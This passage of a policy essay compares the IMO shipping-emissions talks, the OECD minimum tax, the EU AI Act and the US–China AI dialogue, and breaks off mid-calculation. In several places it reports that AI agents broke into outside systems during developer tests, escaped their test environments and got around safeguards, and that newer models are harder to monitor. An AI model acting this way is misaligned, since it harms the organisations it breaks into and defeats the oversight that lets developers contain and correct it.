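On 16 March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to end consideration of the framework and to avoid restricting any fuel, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The members did not do so. The UCL Shipping and Oceans Research Group's *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework* (2026) counted 59 states that accepted the approved text as the basis for further work at the members' meeting in late April. Five of those states had voted for delay in October, and ten had abstained or taken no position. A rival proposal from Argentina and others, with no carbon price, had 24 supporters, and a Japanese proposal had seven.

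The State Department nevertheless claimed success, because the members had agreed to keep discussing alternatives that could remove the carbon price. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the department named Saudi Arabia, Liberia, Panama and Argentina as partners. The count of 59 probably overstates how many would have voted for adoption, because nobody had to vote that week and a government could speak in favor of the framework at little risk.

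By September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported central pricing and collection, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). Trump told the UN General Assembly that while he was president "there will be no global taxes". A last working group ended on 27 November without an agreed text. Support had grown there for letting shipowners pay directly into projects instead of a central fund, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

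The extraordinary session was due to resume on 4 December 2026 to vote. On 30 November delegates agreed to use that day for more negotiation, which pushed the earliest possible adoption into 2027, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Schuler reported on 3 December in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) that governments were also preparing to reopen key provisions. The UCL group thought that adoption in the first half of 2027 could bring the rules into effect on 1 January 2029, a year later than originally planned.

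### How the minimum tax reaches a holdout's companies

The second agreement, on a global minimum tax, is known as Pillar Two. It was reached in 2021 by the Inclusive Framework, a tax forum that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for more than 140 jurisdictions. Under Pillar Two, a corporate group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax in every jurisdiction where it operates, as the accounting firm PKF explains in *Pillar Two in 2026* (2026). The agreement is a set of model rules that each country puts into its own law, rather than a treaty. President Biden's government accepted the plan, but Congress never enacted it.

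When a multinational group pays less than 15% tax on its profits in a country, that country has the first claim to the difference, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not collect, the parent company's country can, under the income inclusion rule. If neither collects, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates do so.

Suppose a group has its parent in country H and a subsidiary in country L. The subsidiary earns €100 million and pays 5% tax. The shortfall is

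(15% − 5%) × €100 million = €10 million.

Neither L nor H has adopted the rules, but the group also operates in countries A and B, which have. They divide the €10 million by a formula that gives equal weight to employees and to tangible assets such as factories, and ignores countries without the rule. If A has 60% of the group's employees in the two countries and 20% of its assets there, its share is

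½ × 60% + ½ × 20% = 40%, or €4 million.

B collects the other €6 million. Each country can collect by refusing tax deductions to the group's local company until its bill has risen by that amount. (The example leaves out an allowance for payroll and assets in L.)

Staying out has therefore not protected Country H's company. Unlike a trade ban on non-parties, the rule also earns its members money. It could also reach profits made in H. If tax credits cut the parent's rate on €1 billion of home profit to 12%, A and B could claim another €30 million. Until the end of 2025, a temporary exemption shielded home profits in countries with a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, including the United States.

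### The American objection and section 899

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared that the tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. His government objected to other countries taxing American companies on income earned in America, especially where Congress had deliberately lowered the tax through credits. It also argued that American groups already faced minimum taxes at home. This second argument became the official reason for exempting them, as US law was deemed robust enough in taxing domestic and foreign profits, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

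The first argument is serious, because the rule would let foreign governments undo a tax policy that only Americans can vote to change. The second is less convincing. The American minimum tax on foreign profits averages tax rates across countries, so €100 million of profit taxed at 5% in one country and €100 million taxed at 25% in another count as €200 million taxed at 15%. The OECD rules calculate the rate for each country separately, so the profit taxed at 5% would fall below their 15% minimum.

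Congress then threatened to retaliate through Section 899 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The section would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries with taxes that Washington judged unfair, such as the undertaxed profits rule. The version the House passed in May 2025 allowed increases of up to 20 percentage points. Many countries that had adopted the rule had large investments in the United States.

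On 26 June the US Treasury announced an understanding with the other G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom). Two days later the G7 (2025) published its terms. American-parented groups would be fully exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on both domestic and foreign profits. The statement described the Senate's removal of section 899 as "crucial to this overall understanding". The six governments had all put at least part of the minimum tax into law. They said they wanted to preserve its gains and make the tax system more stable, but the text leaves little doubt that they also wanted to avoid the penalty in section 899.

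### What the January 2026 arrangement left in force

On 5 January 2026 the wider Inclusive Framework accepted the exemption for financial years starting in 2026 or later. It recognised only the United States as qualifying, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The accounting firm Grant Thornton points out that American groups still owe tax under the full rules for 2024 and 2025. The OECD has promised to review the arrangement by 2029.

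If H in the example is the United States, A and B can no longer collect any of the €10 million. L can collect all of it by adopting a domestic top-up tax, because American groups must still pay such taxes, according to EY (2026). If L does not adopt one, nobody collects the money under the OECD rules, though the separate American tax may take part of it. A French group with the same subsidiary would still owe the €10 million, either to L or to France. The arrangement therefore leaves most of the agreement in place for everyone else but may give American companies an advantage over competitors. It also gives L less reason to tax American groups, since no other member will collect the money if L forgoes it.

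### Could a less exposed coalition have held?

For the minimum tax, the countries with the most power over American groups were also the most exposed to retaliation. A country can collect under the undertaxed profits rule only where a group has staff or assets, and American companies have most of their foreign staff and assets in large, rich economies that also invest heavily in the United States. A coalition of countries with few American ties would have been largely safe from section 899 but could have collected very little. The G7 members might have done better by waiting, since the Senate had already softened the House's version of section 899, and higher taxes on foreign investors would have raised borrowing costs for Americans too. But waiting would have put their own companies' money at risk, and the exemption let them keep taxing profits made on their own territory.

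The shipping coalition was weaker because it had no rules in force to trade away, and each government had to expose itself in a vote before it got anything. It also depended on states that register ships for foreign owners. Liberia and Panama, the two largest, register about a third of the world's tonnage, so they and a few other states with large fleets could have blocked the amendment even after adoption.

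A smaller group can avoid that problem by charging ships at its own ports, whatever flag they fly. The European Union already does this, charging for all emissions on voyages between its ports and half of those on voyages to or from elsewhere. The UCL researchers expected the failure in London to prolong such regional rules. But the European Union has also yielded to pressure. In November 2012, after the United States, China and India objected, it announced that it would suspend a carbon charge on flights to and from other continents. Congress was then about to complete a law allowing the government to bar American airlines from complying.

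In both cases, members found it easier to keep charges on activity within their own territory than to charge a foreign company for its business elsewhere. The same could be true of AI rules. Members might manage to require tests of any model sold in their markets, but penalizing an American developer for models it trains and uses at home would resemble the part of the minimum tax that they gave up.

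## Binding European AI rules and the developers outside Europe

The European Union already regulates foreign AI developers based on what they offer on its territory, the approach that held up best in the tax dispute. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to American and Chinese companies that offer a model in any of the 27 member states, even though neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to it.

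### How the AI Act reaches a foreign developer

The most important rules for frontier developers concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The rules apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, which means making it available there in the course of business, whether for money or for free. Offering the model through a chatbot, a paid API or a downloadable file can be enough. Developers based outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there to deal with regulators.

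Since August 2025 these developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They must also tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do.

Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have further duties. They must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. The risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. Developers must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* quotes Article 55 as requiring these reports "without undue delay".

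The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, to train a model. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 10^15 of them a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. With 10,000 such chips, a developer would reach the threshold in

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

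Frontier developers have much larger clusters, so their leading models are generally well above the threshold. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A developer that trains efficiently can match last year's frontier with less computing power, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models that fall below the threshold. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model is not that dangerous.

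The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and order a developer to restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, though losing its European customers might cost it more.

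### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in broad terms, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. A company that signs can show that it complies by following the code, while others must prove it another way. The table uses the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026.

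| Developers | Country | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | United States | Signed in full |
| xAI | United States | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Meta | United States | Refused |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | China | Not on the list |

Meta complained that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path", according to Kroet (2025). xAI called the code an overreach, TechInformed reported. The company must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

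Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Meta's refusal suggests that companies had a real choice. But Bertuzzi also reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, a strong inducement for companies that would otherwise have to convince a regulator of their compliance from scratch.

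Five large American companies therefore made detailed safety promises to a foreign regulator while their own government objected. No leading Chinese developer accepted the same offer. Many of these companies publish their models for anyone to run, so they may earn too little from European customers to care about easier treatment from the regulator.

### What the Commission has asked of developers

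The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. It asked leading developers how they secure their models, let outside experts test them and monitor them after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The news site Arab48 reported that the recipients included Chinese companies.

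The safety questions followed several accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, agents running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations, also during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

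The reporting duty has worked unevenly. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an accident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents they had had and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents had been doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report is of limited help with incidents that the developer has not noticed.

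According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter from researchers and civil society groups who want the EU to independently check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. By then, the Commission had taken no public action beyond asking questions.

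### Models that reached Europe late

A common objection to European rules is that developers will leave Europe out. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, tested this on 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Developers delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU, compared with 7% in the United Kingdom, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, and Anthropic's web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived there 71 days late.

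Data protection law caused most of these delays. Britain has similar law but fewer delays, which the researchers attribute to stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to AI. Their data end before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act, so they cannot show how developers will react once the Act is enforced. More recently, Apple held back its new Siri AI over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to let rival services work with its devices. The Commission refused an 18-month exemption and said that not launching was Apple's own choice, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*.

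The US government caused the delay that matters most for a treaty, because even a cooperative company may be unable to give European inspectors access if its own government forbids it. After the American export controls of June 2026, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Export controls were not the only obstacle. In May, before the controls took effect, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had held four or five meetings without discussing access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*.

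### Where the Act's reach ends

The hardest cases are models that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the law, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission says developers' duties run from the start of a large training run until they retire the model. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that lawyers have not agreed on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is built around products entering a market.

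*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is exempt. The Act's preamble partly supports this. It exempts a developer's own model only if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and that use does not affect the rights of people in the EU. Lawyers could argue that a secret model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Paris fails that test.

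The Commission's reading is easiest to defend for a model that later goes on sale in Europe, because the developer then has to answer for how it trained and tested the model. If a model never leaves the laboratory, the Commission would have nothing to withdraw from the market and would have to rely on a fine, which the developer would certainly contest in court. Even when a model is on sale, its developer can say that it has shut the model down and moved to another, as the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit pointed out to Soares.

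The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission has no authority over a model that an American or Chinese agency uses only for those purposes.

A developer that publishes an open-weight model under an open licence is exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission could order the developer to stop offering such a model but could not recall existing copies. It would also struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no assets or paying customers in Europe. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

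American pressure may limit enforcement more than any of these gaps. In July 2026 the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The AI Office had only about 125 staff at the time, even after the Commission announced 38 more in July.

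Europe and US AI developers depend on each other, though not equally. According to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to help pay for training and data centres, which gives Europe limited leverage.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, helped to write it, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

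The negotiators made major concessions to keep the support of the United States and its allies. The American delegation wanted the treaty to cover governments but not private companies, while the European Commission wanted both. Under the compromise, the treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party can choose to apply the treaty's rules or to address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence. A government could therefore join without placing any new duty on its AI companies.

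The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. The Europeans had permanently softened its terms in return for a signature that the next administration had no interest in following up.

China took no part in negotiating the convention and has not signed it. A country that did not help write the convention can join only by invitation, after the treaty has taken effect and with the consent of all its parties, so China's absence is not exactly a refusal. In effect, the drafters chose the United States over China as the leading AI power to bring in.

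The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe. That threshold is low, but governments have been slow to ratify. The Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported that the European Parliament approved EU ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, leaving the final decision to the EU's member governments. North Macedonia signed in 2026 and still had to study what ratification would require, Meta.mk reported. The convention had probably not taken effect by the end of 2026, and either way it places no duty on the United States or China.

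For frontier developers, the AI Act matters far more. The EU wrote it without needing American consent, so the law could cover companies, impose fines and require testing.

### Making market access conditional

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that middle powers jointly set conditions for access to their combined markets, as the EU has done alone. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa would join EU members in admitting AI companies only if the companies met common safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). LaForge and Orr want the countries to agree on a plan, with clear limits on frontier development, by the AI summit in Geneva in June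 2027.

Europe's Code of Practice already requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The proposal would turn that voluntary commitment into a condition of sale and extend it to more countries.

Having more members helps most if they accept one another's tests. Suppose that a developer earns €200 million in each of six markets, and that one round of tests and audits costs it €300 million, including sales lost while it waits. If only one country demanded the tests, the developer would leave that market. If all six accepted a single round of tests, it would spend €300 million to keep €1.2 billion, so it would stay. If each country insisted on its own tests, the developer would lose €100 million in each market and leave all six.

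The EU market appears large enough by itself to win commitments from American companies, since some have signed its code. A wider coalition would therefore gain more from better enforcement than from these companies' promises. India or Brazil could use shared test results without building a large AI office, and the EU could draw on testers beyond its present staff. The extra markets might matter more for influencing Chinese developers, particularly if those developers earn more in Asia, Africa and Latin America than in Europe.

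A coalition would still need access to models for testing, which a frontier power can block. If Washington barred foreign testers from a new American model but let the company sell it abroad, members would have to refuse a product their own businesses wanted or drop their testing requirement. Refusing would cost American companies revenue, and they might lobby their government to let the testers in. But a government that regards a model as a military asset may not care much about lost sales.

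Chinese open-weight models would be easier to test, since testers can download them without permission. Keeping an unsafe one out would be much harder, because members could stop cloud companies and public agencies from using it but could not stop individuals from running it on their own machines.

The accidents of 2026 expose another weakness in the proposal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check before release would have come too late. Independent audits could help if they covered how a company contains its models during training and testing, and if a company that failed lost market access for all its products. Members could write that rule clearly from the start to avoid a dispute like the one over the AI Act's exemption for testing. They should expect Washington to resist the rule, as it resisted the minimum tax until American companies got an exemption.

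American law may make it easier to demand such audits. MINT reports that, from January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. If the coalition accepted a thorough Illinois audit as proof of compliance, the largest developers would pay little extra, and the US government would find it harder to call the requirement an attack on American companies.

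## The September 2026 call by twenty governments and the US–China channel

On 21 September 2026, 20 governments, not including the United States or China, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for a possible international institution to oversee them. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. None of the 20 governments is part of that dialogue. LaForge and Orr made their market-access proposal a few weeks later.

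### What the twenty governments asked for

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems.

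The twenty governments want developers to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

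Only a law can make companies test their AI models, and the signatories did not promise to pass one. Those in the European Union already have the AI Act, but most of the others have no comparable law.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is. The atomic agency has its own inspectors, and both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to it from its founding in 1957. The proposed institution would "enable" verification, which might only mean developing methods for others to use, and its role in convening states would not let it order a developer to stop. The call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of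 frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

The thresholds would be hard to use without the United States and China. They concern what a model can do, so somebody has to test a model to know whether it has crossed one. The signatories could test models on sale in their own countries, but for a model still inside an American or Chinese laboratory, the institution would have to rely on the company or its government to report any crossing.

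The signatories did not ask for a slowdown either, although Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for one earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Its absence probably made the text easier to sign. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support in modest terms, saying that the risks cross borders and that effective safeguards need international cooperation.

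AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the call as too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. The AI Act does give Europe powers it has barely used. Prison is less likely, because hacking laws usually require intent, which would be hard to prove against an executive whose AI agents broke into another company during a test. Enforcing existing law also does nothing for Kenya or Moldova, which have no regulator able to deter a frontier developer.

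### Twenty countries, 22 signatures

News reports gave different numbers of signatories, mostly because they counted different things. The Finnish president's list has 22 names. Finland appears twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye.
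- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.
- **Africa and North America:** Kenya, South Africa and Canada.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The 22 names on the call include the Commission and two signatories from Finland, which leaves 20 countries. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have signed late, since the list stayed open to other leaders.

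The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips, did not sign either. The Netherlands was the only signatory with strong control over the chip supply chain.

The call gives no reasons for any country's absence, and neither Britain nor India appears to have explained its own. Their earlier choices don't show much of a pattern. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which India co-chaired, China signed the declaration but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The September call is more specific about security, so that objection would not easily explain Britain's absence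 from it.

### The American objection and the UN panel

Washington's position is much clearer. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

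The United States objects to more than regulation. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. The panel cannot make rules or inspect anyone. In February 2026, 117 states, including China, voted to appoint its members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

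The vote did not stop the panel, and American scientists sit on it. The panel published its first thematic brief on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both the brief and the launch, and urged experts from frontier laboratories to take part in the panel's work. A scientific body loses little when a leading power votes against it, because researchers can still read papers and talk to colleagues. The institution proposed in the September call would lose much more, because its testers would need access to the models.

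China's vote for the panel makes its absence from the call harder to explain. Beijing says it supports a central role for the United Nations in AI governance, and the call proposes a UN institution. China may not have wanted to join a text that others had written, particularly while promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. It may also have objected to mandatory testing by outsiders, or preferred to settle matters with Trump three days later.

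### The Paris declaration of November 2026

France had not signed the September call, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a remote follow-up meeting of governments and companies, which produced a joint declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), four civil society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral AI.

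The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models for loss of control and for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository of testing tools and results. Developers committed to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions.

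Only five of the September call's 20 countries were among the first to sign in Paris, so the more detailed Paris text started with less support. But it brought in two of the leading American developers, which the September call had addressed but not included. The list did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. Washington could still stop the American companies from sharing what they promised to share, as it stopped foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

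Several governments attended the meeting without signing at first. cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* lists the prime ministers of Britain and Japan and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the participants. Britain's Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's Sanae Takaichi supported more exchanges on testing but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Both governments may object more to common rules than to technical cooperation. The declaration relies partly on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing institutes that the United States helped to found in 2024. American testers could therefore work on some of the same methods without their government endorsing the declaration.

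### The American and Chinese texts compared

American and Chinese economic officials discussed an incident channel on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Each government then published its own account, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
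| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

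The accounts match closely, apart from the vocabulary. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, but the Chinese text kept "AI". Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not yet exist, so if an official years from now reads the American text in that sense, an accident with an ordinary model might not count as an incident.

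Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Some commentators compared the channel with the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963 after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving the possible detonation of a nuclear weapon. Neither the United States nor China has yet said what it must report, so their channel resembles the hotline before the 1971 agreement.

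Trump was open about how little he meant to concede. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI development must always remain under human control. After the summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months, about half what he claimed. If Trump overestimates his lead, he will also underestimate what he could gain from a mutual limit, because he thinks he has more time than he does.

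### What the November exchange produced

By early November the American plans were slightly more specific. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two governments were still setting up the incident channel.

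Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. According to the US-funded broadcaster VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

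In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. The Shenzhen understanding is broader, covering all major military action, but it rests on one American official's description. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if Washington wants to promise restraint without making the promise enforceable.

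It is not clear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the planned "exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting. If that reading is right, the two governments met their deadline by discussing AI at a summit that also covered trade and chips. After the summit, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has licensed some, such as Nvidia's H200. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

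The record of earlier talks is discouraging. American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold a second under Biden. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Even an established channel can go unused in the kind of crisis it was meant for. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

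### How much an unverified warning is worth

One argument for the US–China channel is that only the American and Chinese governments can order a dangerous training run in their countries to stop, and each is more likely to do so if the other does. A call from Norway or Finland cannot assure either government that the other will stop. The nuclear treaties of 1963 and 1968 give this view some support, since they came out of talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on terms acceptable to both.

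The 1963 hotline let American and Soviet leaders exchange messages quickly, and they used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 to explain their intentions, but it did not restrain either side. Restraint came from separate negotiations in which both governments wanted limits. Trump entered the September summit saying he wanted no limits, so for now the US–China channel can at most prevent a misunderstanding.

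How well it could do that depends on whether warnings come with evidence. Suppose an AI agent traced to an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese bank, and Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate. If it was an accident, Washington would report it 80% of the time, since sometimes it would not know. If it was deliberate, Washington would still claim an accident half the time. When a message arrives, Beijing should put the chance of a deliberate attack at

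(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.10 ÷ 0.74, or about 14%.

The message has barely reassured anyone. If no message arrives, the chance rises to

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.10 ÷ 0.26, or about 38%.

Now suppose that a warning counts only if it comes with the agent's activity logs, and that a deliberate attacker could produce convincing false ones just 5% of the time. A warning with logs would cut the chance of a deliberate attack to

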